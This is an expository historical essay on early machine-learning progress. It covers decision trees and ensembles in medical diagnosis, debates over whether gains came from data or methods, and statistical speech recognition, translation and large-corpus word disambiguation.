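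Quinlan's solution, the gain ratio, divides a question's gain by the entropy of its answers. Sixteen equally common answers have an entropy of 4 bits, so the record number scores 1/4, or 0.25. The rash splits the patients 4 to 12, which has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so it scores 0.311/0.811, or 0.38. A ratio can be large just because its divisor is tiny, so Quinlan considered only questions with at least average gain. The rash passes that test if the records also contain a handful of attributes that reveal almost nothing, which lower the average.

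To choose a cut-off for a numerical measurement, the program sorts the recorded values and tries one between each neighbouring pair, so 215 patients give at most 214 possible cut-offs for age. The cut-off of 62.5 years in the heart-attack tree comes from splitting halfway between patients aged 62 and 63.

Missing values were harder to handle. Quinlan first tried guessing them, but on three important attributes of the chess task, the best guessing method was wrong about a fifth of the time. Treating "unknown" as another answer was worse in principle, because gaps could make a question look more informative. The method that worked split a case among all the branches, in proportion to the training cases. If a quarter of the training patients had a rash, a patient with no record of one counts as a quarter of a case in the rash branch and three-quarters in the other. If that patient has no fever,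 the first part ends at "ill" and the second at "healthy", so the program answers "healthy" by 0.75 to 0.25. With a tenth of all values missing, trees that used this method still classified nearly 90% of the chess cases correctly.

C4.5, which Quinlan published in 1993, combined all of these with pruning that estimates errors by a formula instead of by cross-validation. Few of the parts were new that year. The gain ratio and the fractional cases were already in Quinlan's 1986 paper, and C4.5 took its method for handling numeric values from CART. But ID3 was about 600 lines of code and C4.5 was about 9,000, and the extra code let C4.5 work on records as hospitals kept them.

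### Combining many trees

A single tree depends heavily on which patients are in the records. Replacing a few cases can change the first question and, as a result, every question below it. In the late 1990s researchers began to reduce this problem by growing many trees and combining their diagnoses by vote.

Breiman's version, bagging (1996), gives each tree a slightly different set of records. If there are 16 patients, the program draws a record at random 16 times, putting each one back before the next draw. On average, about 10 of the 16 patients appear in the resulting set, some more than once. The program grows a full tree from this set without pruning, then repeats the process many times. A new patient gets the diagnosis that most of the trees give.

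Voting helps because the trees make different mistakes. If three trees are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with a probability of

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Trees learned from the same records share many of their mistakes, so combining them improves accuracy less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If they all made the same mistakes, combining them would not improve accuracy at all.

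The version of boosting that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997 builds trees one after another, giving more weight to the cases the previous tree got wrong. All 16 patients start with equal weight. If the first tree tests only for the rash, it misses the four ill patients who don't have one. The program then raises their weight until they make up half of the total, so each of them counts three times as much as a patient the tree got right. All four have a fever, so the next tree tests for fever. In the final vote, the more accurate trees count for more. Boosting is weaker when records are unreliable, because a patient with a wrong diagnosis on file is treated as a hard case and keeps gaining weight.

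Voting also gives up much of what made trees attractive to doctors. Anyone can follow the three questions of the heart-attack tree or rewrite them as if-then rules, but nobody can check a hundred trees that way. Even a single large tree could be hard to follow, and Quinlan admits that experts often recognised little from their own field in such trees. Alen Shapiro, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, made one large, opaque tree intelligible by having an expert help break the problem into nine smaller problems, but this brought back some of the interviewing that tree learning was supposed to replace.

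### New principles and refinements

Much of the method is older than ID3 and CART, as the dates collected from Loh, Nilsson and Quinlan show.

| Part of the method | Early use in tree learning |
|---|---|
| Growing a tree from examples | Late 1950s, in EPAM |
| Cut-offs for numerical measurements | 1963, in the statistical program AID |
| Weighing the cost of mistakes | 1966, in CLS |
| Entropy and the Gini index | 1972, as options for THAID |
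| Statistical checks on questions | 1980, in CHAID |
| Pruning a full-grown tree with cross-validation | 1984, in CART |
| Gain ratio | Mid-1980s, in Quinlan's work |
| Voting by many trees | 1996 and 1997, in bagging and boosting |

Feigenbaum, who later became known for the expert systems that relied on interviews, wrote EPAM as a model of how people memorise nonsense syllables. The principle of learning a tree from cases was therefore available before 1970, even to the people who went on to write rules by hand.

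ID3's information gain, the gain ratio and the handling of missing values all refine that principle. The earlier CLS considered both the cost of making a measurement and the cost of a wrong answer. ID3 dropped both costs, along with the look-ahead. CART brought back the cost of wrong answers, which the heart-attack study needed.

Pruning with cross-validation is more plausibly a new principle, at least within tree learning. Earlier programs evaluated each question on the training cases, while CART evaluated whole trees by their expected errors on new patients. Statisticians already knew about cross-validation, but building the whole procedure around it was new.

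Voting among many trees was a bigger change, because the result is no longer one sequence of questions. It was also partly an adaptation to larger computers. A hundred trees take about a hundred times as much computation as one, which a computer of the late 1990s could handle easily but which would have been too much for most users of CLS.

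## Did computer diagnosis improve through more cases or better methods?

No known study has separated the effects of data and methods on the gains in computer diagnosis from 1970 to 2000. Researchers can measure progress in chess software by running an old program and a new one on the same machine. For diagnosis, they would have to train an old method and a new one on the same small collection of patient records, then on the same large one, and compare the four results. Grace's study of algorithmic progress in six fields did not include diagnosis. The evidence comes from trials of complete systems, which usually changed data and methods together, and from laboratory experiments that changed only one of the two.

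### Abdominal pain in Leeds

In 1971 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds tested a diagnostic program on emergency patients with sudden abdominal pain. The program chose among seven conditions, including appendicitis and "non-specific" pain, which usually needs no operation. It used Bayes's theorem, an eighteenth-century rule of probability. For each condition, it multiplied the share of earlier patients who had the condition by the frequency of each of the new patient's symptoms among those patients.

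Suppose 40 of 100 earlier patients had appendicitis and 60 had non-specific pain. Pain in the lower right abdomen occurred in 75% of the appendicitis patients and 30% of the others. Tensed abdominal muscles occurred in 80% and 20%, respectively. A new patient has both signs. The score for appendicitis is 40 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 24, and the score for non-specific pain is 60 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3.6. The probability of appendicitis is therefore 24 / (24 + 3.6), or 87%. The multiplication treats the signs as unrelated among patients with the same condition, which is rarely exactly true.

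The program's first choice was right for 279 of 304 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor who saw each patient was right for 242, or 79.6%, even though that doctor often arrived hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the doctors identified 75. It wrongly classed 6 patients with non-specific pain as having suspected appendicitis, compared with 27 for the doctors. Ten of the program's 25 errors were unavoidable, because eight patients had conditions that were not on its list of possible diagnoses and the doctors could not agree on what to enter for the other two.

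*Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) describes a related trial with 472 patients, in which the program drew on the records of 600 earlier patients. The formula was two centuries old, so the Leeds team's main advance was a carefully recorded collection of cases and a computer that could use it on the ward. This is probably the best example of progress through data in early computer diagnosis, though it doesn't show whether 300 records would have done as well.

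Some of the benefit came from doctors becoming better at diagnosis themselves. *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues, 1975) reports that the accuracy of doctors' unaided diagnoses rose from 73% to 84% during the first five months of using a simpler version of the diagnostic system. When the computer stopped giving them feedback, their accuracy fell back towards its old level.

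### Rules from experts and rules from cases

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky of the University of Illinois published a direct comparison of rules written from experts' advice and rules learned from examples. The rules diagnosed diseases in soybean plants, a task with the same form as medical diagnosis. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes both sets of rules. The researchers wrote one set from plant pathologists' explanations of how they recognised each disease. A program learned the other set from a few hundred plants that pathologists had diagnosed.

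Each of the experts' rules gave a plant a score for one disease. The main conditions counted for 80% of the score and the supporting conditions for 20%. For example, a plant with mildew on the upper side of its leaves in August meets all three main conditions for powdery mildew and one of the two supporting ones, so it scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. For downy mildew it meets six of seven main conditions and one of two supporting ones, so it scores 0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79. The program lists powdery mildew first and, because the scores differ by less than 0.2, includes downy mildew as an alternative.

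| Result on 340 test cases | Experts' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among the suggestions | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of suggestions | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules nearly always included the right disease but often ranked it too low. The pathologists seem to have known which signs mattered, but turning that knowledge into scores was difficult. The researchers had assumed the weights of 80% and 20%, so the low rankings may not be entirely the pathologists' fault. The learned rules also depended on expert knowledge, because pathologists had diagnosed the training cases.

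In *Soybean data explanation* (in Bloedorn 1992), Marion Edwards reports that she could not reproduce the result from the public version of the data. The data listed the plant's stem as both normal and fallen over in 144 cases, probably because somebody had swapped "yes" and "no". Correcting such contradictions raised the average success rate in her own test of the experts' rules only from 82.9% to 83.0%.

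The comparison had the same result for thyroid disease. Quinlan, Compton and colleagues (1987), in *Inductive knowledge acquisition*, applied tree learning at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, where a hand-written system had interpreted about 6,000 thyroid tests a year since 1984. A set of 3,163 thyroid cases from this work became a standard test for learning programs. *Evaluation of the Use of Induction* (1994) describes two other thyroid programs, which researchers built by machine learning from diagnosed cases and from an expert's rules. Both diagnosed test cases better than a program built in the usual way, by interviewing an expert.

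Learning from cases instead of interviewing experts changed both the source of knowledge and the method, so the gain came from both. It did not require a large collection, since a few hundred soybean cases were enough.

### Chest pain and general medicine

Emergency doctors often admit patients with chest pain to a coronary care unit because they cannot rule out a heart attack, and many of these patients have not had one. The cardiologist Lee Goldman and colleagues tried to reduce such admissions with a decision tree. *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients* (1982) describes how they built the tree from data on 482 patients at one hospital and tested it on 468 at another, where it did about as well as the doctors.

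Six years later, Goldman, Cook and colleagues (1988) published a revised tree in *A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients*. They built it from 1,379 patients at two hospitals and tested it on 4,770 at six. The tree detected 88.0% of heart attacks, compared with 87.8% for the doctors' admission decisions. It correctly ruled out a heart attack in 74% of the patients who had not had one, compared with 71% for the doctors. Following the tree would have cut unnecessary admissions to coronary care by 11.5%.

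Between the two versions, the number of training cases nearly tripled, and the tree went from matching doctors to slightly outperforming them. But the team had also revised the tree and tested it on different patients against different doctors, so we can't attribute the improvement to the extra cases.

Programs for general medicine had a much wider task. In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 difficult cases that ten expert doctors had prepared from real patients. The programs had the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. On average, they suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable, but each also added about two per case that the experts had overlooked and then judged relevant.

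These scores are well below the 91.8% in Leeds, but the Leeds program chose among only seven conditions in ordinary admissions. A general program can also fail because nobody has entered the disease in its knowledge base. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships among performance scores of four diagnostic decision support systems*, therefore recorded separately whether each knowledge base contained the diagnosis. The trial compared four products at one point in time, so it shows little about how such programs had improved.

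*Computer-Assisted Adult Medical Diagnosis*, a 1990 review, found that systems based on probabilities had progressed further than those based on "artificial intelligence". It attributed this to theoretical limits and the enormity of the task. The review also presented Meditel, a probabilistic system, so its comparison was not disinterested.

### What extra cases add

A learning curve plots a program's accuracy against the number of training cases. To draw one, researchers train the same method on random samples of increasing size and test each result on cases they have kept aside. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens. Measured in errors, a simple version is

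error = a + b / √n

where n is the number of cases. With a at 10% and b at 100 percentage points, the error is 20% with 100 cases, 15% with 400, 12.5% with 1,600 and 11.25% with 6,400. Each fourfold increase halves the part of the error that more cases can remove. The other part, a, remains however many patients the hospital adds. It includes patients whose records do not settle the diagnosis, which only better measurements can cure, and any patterns that the method cannot represent. Real curves do not all follow this formula, but most flatten in a similar way.

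Jason Catlett's 1991 thesis at the University of Sydney examined decision-tree learning on databases that were very large for the time. Growing a tree from a sample saved computation, but the tree was often clearly less accurate than one grown from all the records. So for some tasks, thousands of cases were too few for accuracy to level off.

In 1997, Tim Oates and David Jensen tested five methods of pruning decision trees on 19 data sets, gradually increasing the number of training cases. The trees often kept growing in proportion to the number of cases, even after their accuracy had stopped improving. Randomly discarding cases produced trees that were much smaller and just as accurate.

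ID3's statistical check can cause this because it accepts more questions as the number of records grows. Suppose 10% of the patients in a group are ill, and a question divides the group into halves with illness rates of 9% and 11%. The check rejects this question with 200 patients but accepts it with 20,000. Most patients in both halves are still healthy, so the tree gives everyone the same diagnosis as before. C4.5 and CART prune by estimated errors and would remove this question, but Oates and Jensen found that trees also grew too large with error-based pruning.

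Extra cases can also change which method is best. In 2003 Claudia Perlich, Foster Provost and Jeffrey Simonoff compared learning curves for decision trees and logistic regression on 36 data sets. Logistic regression adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability. It tended to win with few cases and trees with many, and the two curves often crossed within a single data set. Invented figures show what this does to any division of credit:

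| Accuracy | 200 cases | 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 82% |
| Decision tree | 76% | 88% |

A hospital that goes from logistic regression with 200 cases to a decision tree with 20,000 gains 8 points of accuracy. If it collects the cases first, the extra data adds 2 points and the new method adds 6. If it changes the method first, accuracy drops by 4 points, and the extra data then adds 12. The chess estimates also depended on the order of the changes, but the new program did not reduce performance in either order.

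Most of the diagnostic studies described here trained on 200 to 1,400 patients. If Perlich and colleagues' pattern applied to these studies, many early users of decision trees had too few cases to benefit fully from the method.

### What better methods add on the same cases

Researchers put much thought into how ID3 and CART should choose the questions in a decision tree. Holte (1993) reprints a test by Wray Buntine and Tim Niblett of four ways of choosing, including random choice. On thyroid records, trees built with the three deliberate methods misclassified 0.95% to 1.27% of cases, while those built with random choice misclassified 7.44% and were about six times as large. On records where the task was to predict whether breast cancer would return, all four methods had error rates between 27.2% and 29.7%. Careful choice hardly helped there, presumably because the recorded facts were weak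 predictors of recurrence.

Robert Holte's own experiment was to restrict a program to one question. The program, 1R, tries each recorded attribute in turn and keeps the one that best predicts the class by itself. On most of 16 commonly used data sets, its rules were only a few percentage points less accurate than trees from C4, the forerunner of C4.5. In Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, a later table adds trees with two levels of questions. These are the results for the medical data sets:

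| Records | Always the most common outcome | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer recurrence | 70.3% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Hepatitis | 79.4% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| Appendicitis | 80.2% | 80.0% | 88.6% |
| Thyroid disease | 90.7% | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| Diabetes | 65.1% | 73.6% | 74.8% |
| Heart disease | 54.5% | 70.9% | 67.1% |

For breast cancer and hepatitis, a program did best by ignoring the records and naming the most common outcome every time. For diabetes and heart disease, asking one question was nearly as accurate as asking two levels of questions. For appendicitis, one question didn't help, but two levels raised accuracy by more than 8 points. Across all 15 data sets in the table, two-level trees beat C4.5 on four. Holte recalls that the 1993 result "caused quite a stir", because nobody had suspected how much of C4.5's accuracy came from its first question.

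The larger comparisons did not find one winning method either. StatLog, a European project that reported in 1994, ran about 20 methods from statistics, tree learning and neural networks on about 20 data sets. The best method varied with the data, and the simple weighted sums of classical statistics did surprisingly well. In 2000 Tjen-Sien Lim, Wei-Yin Loh and Yu-Shan Shih tested 33 methods on 16 data sets and 16 copies of them with irrelevant measurements added. The most accurate method was a modern statistical one, but its lead over 20 of the others was too small to rule out chance. Logistic regression, which is older than any of the tree programs in the test, came second.

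Combining the votes of many decision trees gave a more consistent gain. In 1996 Quinlan applied bagging and boosting to C4.5 on 27 data sets. Bagging reduced errors by about 10% on average and helped on 24 of the data sets. Boosting reduced errors by about 15% on average, but it helped on 21 data sets and increased errors on six. A 15% reduction lowers an error rate of 20% to 17%. On the invented learning curve above, a hospital starting with 100 cases would need about twice as many to get the same improvement.

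Averaging models was an older idea than either method. *Multiple decision trees* (2013), an electronic reissue of a paper from the late 1980s, explains that relying on a single model is riskiest when data is scarce, because a small number of cases gives little reason to prefer one model to another. Averaging can therefore partly make up for a hospital's shortage of cases.

### The dispute over an "illusion of progress"

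The statistician David Hand generalized from results like these in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). He accepted that methods had advanced but argued that their practical benefit was much smaller than researchers believed.

Part of the argument is mathematical. Suppose each measurement has a correlation of τ with the outcome and ρ with every other measurement. Then d measurements together account for a share

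dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

of the variation in the outcome. If τ and ρ are both 0.5, one measurement accounts for 25%, two for 33%, three for 37.5% and four for 40%. Each one is as informative as the first, but most of its information is already in the others. Hand expected the same of methods, with simple ones taking most of the available gain and complicated ones competing for the rest.

Robert Stine of the University of Pennsylvania showed that the opposite can also happen, with each added measurement explaining more than the last. In *Comment* (2006), he constructed four equally informative measurements whose errors cancel when a program adds all four together. One measurement accounts for 3% of the variation, two for 11%, three for 24% and all four for 100%. His point was only that an invented example can support either side, and he did not suggest that such data are common.

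Hand also had real data. For ten randomly chosen data sets, he compared the best result in the literature with linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that classifies by a weighted sum. Three of the ten were medical:

| Records | Error if always naming the most common class | Error of the 1936 method | Lowest published error | Share of the possible gain from the 1936 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
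| Diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% |
| Breast tumours | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 96% |

Jerome Friedman, one of the four statisticians who developed CART, interpreted the same table differently. In *Comment* (2006), he pointed out that on more than half of the ten data sets the old method made at least 45% more errors than the best one. For breast tumours, the old method would misclassify 38 patients in 1,000 instead of 26. Hand's percentage makes that difference look negligible, but the harm depends on the number of errors, and 12 more wrong diagnoses matter to a clinic. In Hand's favour, the lowest published error is the best of many attempts, so it overstates the newer methods' advantage.

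Friedman also objects to using error rates at all. A program that gives a patient a 51% chance of being ill and one that gives 99% both answer "ill", so the difference doesn't show up in their error rates. Newer methods may estimate the probabilities much better without changing many answers. This matters for chest pain because doctors need to know how likely a heart attack is. According to the medical publisher Skyscape, Goldman's 1988 tree sorts patients into 14 groups whose chance of a heart attack ranges from 1% to 75%.

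In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand agreed that small gains can be valuable in medical screening, but only if future patients resemble those in the training records. He regarded this condition as the weak point of laboratory comparisons. In his example from a British bank, a tree learned from early loan customers at first predicted bad loans better than a weighted sum did, but its advantage faded as the customers changed. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank could not have used the tree until about when its advantage disappeared. In another *Comment* (2006), the credit-scoring specialist Gayler agreed that the nature of such work pushes practitioners towards simple techniques.

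Friedman replied that newer methods need not be fragile. Most have a setting that limits how closely they fit the training cases, and a careful user can tighten that limit if conditions are likely to change. He counted bagging and boosting among the major advances of the previous ten years. Hand did not deny this, and by the end they disagreed mostly about how large an advance must be to count as major.

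They did agree that good, representative training data usually matters more than the choice of method. Hand went further and suggested that the best way to improve a program dramatically is to record a new, informative measurement for each case. Neither tested these claims on hospital records, but the breast-cancer results fit them well, because the records predicted so little that no choice of questions made up for it.

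### From one hospital to another

Hospitals differ in which patients seek treatment, how old they are and how ill they are when they arrive. Hand expected the broad features of a diagnostic rule to work at other hospitals and the fine details to fail. By this reasoning, small decision trees should work well at other hospitals, and Goldman's did. The 1982 version performed as well as doctors at a hospital that had contributed no training cases, and the 1988 version still performed well across two university hospitals and four community hospitals combined.

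A later test shows how much the figures can still depend on the patients. In *The Goldman algorithm revisited* (1999), Qamar, McPherson and colleagues applied the tree to 200 patients admitted to a community hospital with a suspected heart attack. It identified all 137 who had had one. It correctly ruled out a heart attack in 33 of the other 63, or 52%, compared with 74% in the 1988 trial. Doctors had already been concerned enough to put those 63 in coronary care, so they were probably harder to distinguish from heart attack patients than most people with chest pain. Among 762 patients with chest pain and other initial diagnoses, 27 turned out to have had a heart attack, and the tree identified 23 of them.

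The largest trial of the period tested the Leeds program at eight centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared the doctors' performance before and after the computers arrived. The share of correct initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. But the doctors had also begun to record symptoms on structured forms and receive feedback on their results. Much of the gain could have come from these changes rather than from the program's calculations, since unaided doctors had improved quickly with feedback in the 1975 trial.

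## What drove progress in speech, language and automated reasoning?

Few AI programs ran on computers as powerful as those that played chess. In *Power and Presence*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec (1998) estimated that the computing power available to an individual AI program stayed near one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990. He named chess as the main exception and thought there were probably others in valuable fields such as oil exploration and intelligence gathering. After 1990, the available power doubled every year. A later version of his chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, shows it at 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

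### Thirty years at about 1 MIPS

Moravec explained the long standstill by the falling budgets of AI researchers, who moved to cheaper machines about as fast as computers improved.

| Period | Typical price of a computer for AI research |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10,000,000 |
| 1970s | $1,000,000 |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 |
| 1990s | A few thousand dollars |

By his account, computing power doubled every two years until 1980 and every 18 months in the 1980s. If that holds for computing power per dollar, it doubled about 13 times between 1965 and 1988, a factor of roughly 7,000. The price of a typical machine fell by a factor of 1,000 over the same period, so the typical machine became about seven times faster and the standstill was not quite complete. The leading chess machines became 194 times faster between 1978 and 1988 alone.

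In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned whether Moravec should have looked at the typical machine. He argued that if progress depends on the best computer any researcher has, Moravec needed to show how fast the best ones were. Moravec replied that AI projects could never afford a supercomputer, and that the ones used for chess were being tested before delivery to weapons laboratories. A few AI laboratories did receive a Connection Machine, which had thousands of small processors. But in 1992 Moravec could get only about 40 MIPS out of one for his robot program, while his desktop computer supplied 20.

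MIPS also measures speed, not total computation. Moravec himself had run learning programs on a few dozen machines for weeks over the holidays. Slow machines limited robots and speech recognisers, which have to respond quickly, more than programs that could learn a decision tree overnight.

If Moravec's figure is right to within a factor of ten, faster machines explain little of AI's progress before 1990 outside chess and the other exceptions. But Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI performance improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, so a standstill in hardware would have held the field back. By contrast, he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, considered existing computers fast enough for human-level AI and believed that only theoretical breakthroughs were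 missing.

Hanson's second objection bears on whether chess is typical. Moravec's examples of progress that followed machine speed were chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they expected computing power to limit progress there. They chose problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew.

### Speech: from rules to probabilities

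Speech recognition turns a recording into written words. In 1971 a study group led by the AI pioneer Allen Newell recommended that programs use knowledge at six levels, from raw sound to the meaning of a sentence. ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, then funded several groups to build such systems. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, which Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon wrote with two co-authors, contrasts two designs from his group. Hearsay had separate modules for different kinds of knowledge, which worked together to guess the words. The graduate students Jim and Janet Baker built Dragon, which put every level into a single statistical model.

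Dragon used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of states that the program cannot observe directly, such as the successive sounds of a word. At each short time step, the speaker either stays in the current state or moves to the next, and the state produces a piece of sound that the program can observe. Fixed probabilities govern both the change of state and the sound produced. If a step lasts a hundredth of a second and the chance of staying in the state for a long "o" is 0.9, the sound lasts a tenth of a second on average, but the model also allows for faster and slower speakers.

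The program learns these probabilities from recordings. It starts with rough values and uses them to estimate which state produced each piece of sound. It then counts the results to get better values and repeats the process. The recordings need a transcript, but nobody has to mark where each sound begins and ends.

IBM started a speech group in 1972, for a commercial reason that Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*. The company feared that its customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition promised to use a lot of it. Frederick Jelinek, who took over the group that summer, came from information theory and treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. Given the sound A, the program looks for the words W that maximise

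P(A | W) × P(W)

A hidden Markov model gives the first factor, the probability that someone saying W would produce that sound. The second factor is the probability that someone would say W at all.

Suppose a speaker says "the captain left the", followed by a word that could be "ship" or "sheep". The sound fits "sheep" slightly better, with a probability of 0.03 against 0.02. But "ship" has a probability of 0.01 after those words, and "sheep" only 0.0005. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each word, getting 0.0002 for "ship" and 0.000015 for "sheep", so it writes "ship".

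Estimating P(W) for ordinary English was the hard part. A linguist at IBM offered to write "a little grammar" but never did. The group instead estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences in a large body of text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion (5,000³) such sequences. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* reports that IBM's best source of text was 100 million words of legal documents, which the company had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. That collection could contain at most one in 1,250 of the possible sequences.

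A sequence missing from the text would get a probability of zero, and the program could never recognise it. The IBM group therefore mixed three frequencies:

P = λ₃ f(word given the last two) + λ₂ f(word given the last one) + λ₁ f(word)

The weights λ add up to 1. If "captain ship sank" never occurs in the text, the first frequency for "sank" is zero. But if "sank" follows "ship" 2% of the time and makes up 0.01% of all words, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give it a probability of about 0.006.

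By 1984 the group had a system that recognised 5,000 words. The speaker had to pause after each word, and the program had to learn each user's voice separately. Accounts of its speed conflict. Jelinek says that special array processors let it keep up with the speaker, while Communications of the ACM reports that a mainframe worked overnight on each sentence. Either way, the group had far more computing power than Moravec's typical researcher, so its work, like chess, is one of the exceptions.

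### What the recordings added

In 1987 Sphinx, another program from Reddy's group, recognised continuous speech from people whose voices it had not been trained on. Reddy and his co-authors say the key was training hidden Markov models on more speech from many more people. The basic model was already more than ten years old, so much of this advance came from data.

More detailed models also needed more recordings. The pronunciation of a sound depends on its neighbours, so IBM wanted a separate model for each sound with each possible pair of neighbours. With about 50 sounds, that would require 50³, or 125,000, models, which was too many to estimate or use. IBM reduced the number by grouping similar contexts with decision trees, a method also applied to medical diagnosis.

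Few laboratories could collect enough speech and text on their own. In 1987 Jelinek went to DARPA (formerly ARPA) to argue for a large shared collection. This led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. The consortium, the US standards institute NIST and a European counterpart distributed recordings that researchers everywhere could use for training and testing.

The US government's evaluations scored programs by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Sphinx-II had the best accuracy in the 1992 evaluation. As programs improved, researchers moved from restricted sentences to spontaneous speech, so error rates from different years are not directly comparable. Conversational speech remained difficult long after 2000. The speech researcher Roger Moore, whom Grace cites, judged in 2012 that its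 error rates were levelling off at 20% to 50%.

Two studies from 2000 and 2002, also in Grace's survey, measured how the amount of recorded training data affected errors in transcribing broadcast news. Each time the data grew by the same factor, the word error rate fell by about the same number of percentage points. Moore extrapolated such trends and estimated that reaching zero errors would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings, or 68 to 1,140 years of continuous speech. The exact figures mean little because the trends might not continue, but they suggest that by 2000, adding recordings alone was an inefficient way to improve.

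The model's contribution is harder to measure because no test from the period compared rules and hidden Markov models on both a small and a large set of recordings. Jelinek considered Dragon clearly the best system in the ARPA project, where most groups used hand-written rules and stored templates. That suggests the model helped before large collections existed. But Jelinek was not a neutral judge, since his own group used the same approach and later hired the Bakers. He also counts Harpy, another Carnegie Mellon system, as rule-based, while Reddy and his co-authors group it with Dragon because it too searched a single combined model.

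Faster machines mattered most in the final step, turning laboratory systems into products. The Bakers' company spent 15 years developing Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which by the end of the 1990s could transcribe continuous speech on a home computer. Reddy and his co-authors, one of whom led that work, say its algorithms were simpler than others, though no more accurate, and so could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. The speed of those computers had risen from 10 MIPS in 1993 to over 100 in 1997.

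### Translation and grammar

In the late 1980s the IBM group applied its speech formula to translation. To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E), as if the French were a garbled version of an English original. P(E) can correct a crude translation model. For "la maison blanche", a word-for-word model might give "the house white" and "the white house" the same P(F | E), but counts from English text make P(E) much higher for "the white house". Estimating P(F | E) requires text in both languages, and IBM used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament.

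The formula was the same as for speech, so the only new parts were the bilingual text and a way to learn from it which words correspond. Earlier translation programs relied on hand-written grammars, for which bilingual text was not useful.

Programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence changed in the same years. Grace lists reported accuracies of 60% to 77% in 1989, 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. The jump between 1989 and 1992 coincided with the switch from hand-written rules to statistics. According to Communications of the ACM, statistical methods had become mainstream by about 1992. The test sentences differed, so the size of the jump is uncertain. The new programs needed sentences whose grammar people had already marked. IBM had commissioned a collection from the University of Lancaster in 1987, and Jelinek admits that it wanted quantity even if quality suffered somewhat. The annotators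 were native speakers with no training in linguistics.

Progress was slower in extracting facts from text. In an email that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points to FRUMP, a program that a graduate student wrote in 1979 without using any statistics. It got about 40% of the facts right in news stories on subjects such as earthquakes. About 35 years later, the best systems scored in the mid-60s on different tests. Davis warns that the numbers are not comparable, but he sees a common pattern in which a trivial method does fairly well, moderate effort brings a clear gain, and further progress is slow. The one-question rules that did nearly as well as full decision trees on medical records fit the first part of this pattern.

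### A billion words

The best test of whether data or methods mattered more in language came just after the period, in Banko and Brill's *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). The task was to decide which of two or three easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", belongs in a gap. Any well-edited text contains the correct answers, so nobody had to label it by hand, and the researchers could collect a billion words of training text, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They trained four methods on growing portions of it and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, using ten sets of confusable words.

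Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in text. For two of the word pairs, they give exact results for one of the methods:

| Word pair | Accuracy with 1 million words | Accuracy with 1 billion words | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| then, than | 96.2% | 98.8% | 68% |
| among, between | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |

In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill compared a slightly different set of methods and found that the worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. The simplest method looked only at the words immediately before and after the gap and chose whatever had appeared most often between them. It was among the best with a million words and the worst with a billion, so comparisons on small collections could mislead, as they could in diagnosis.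 Combining several methods by vote helped with little text but added almost nothing beyond a million words, and it reduced accuracy on the largest collections.

More text could not remove every error. The researchers examined a sample of the mistakes that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the informative words nearby had not appeared in the training text, so more text might help. In 42%, the nearby words fitted both choices, and only a program that used more of the sentence or its meaning could do better. A 2002 reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even a billion words of text do not give a stable estimate of how common some words are.

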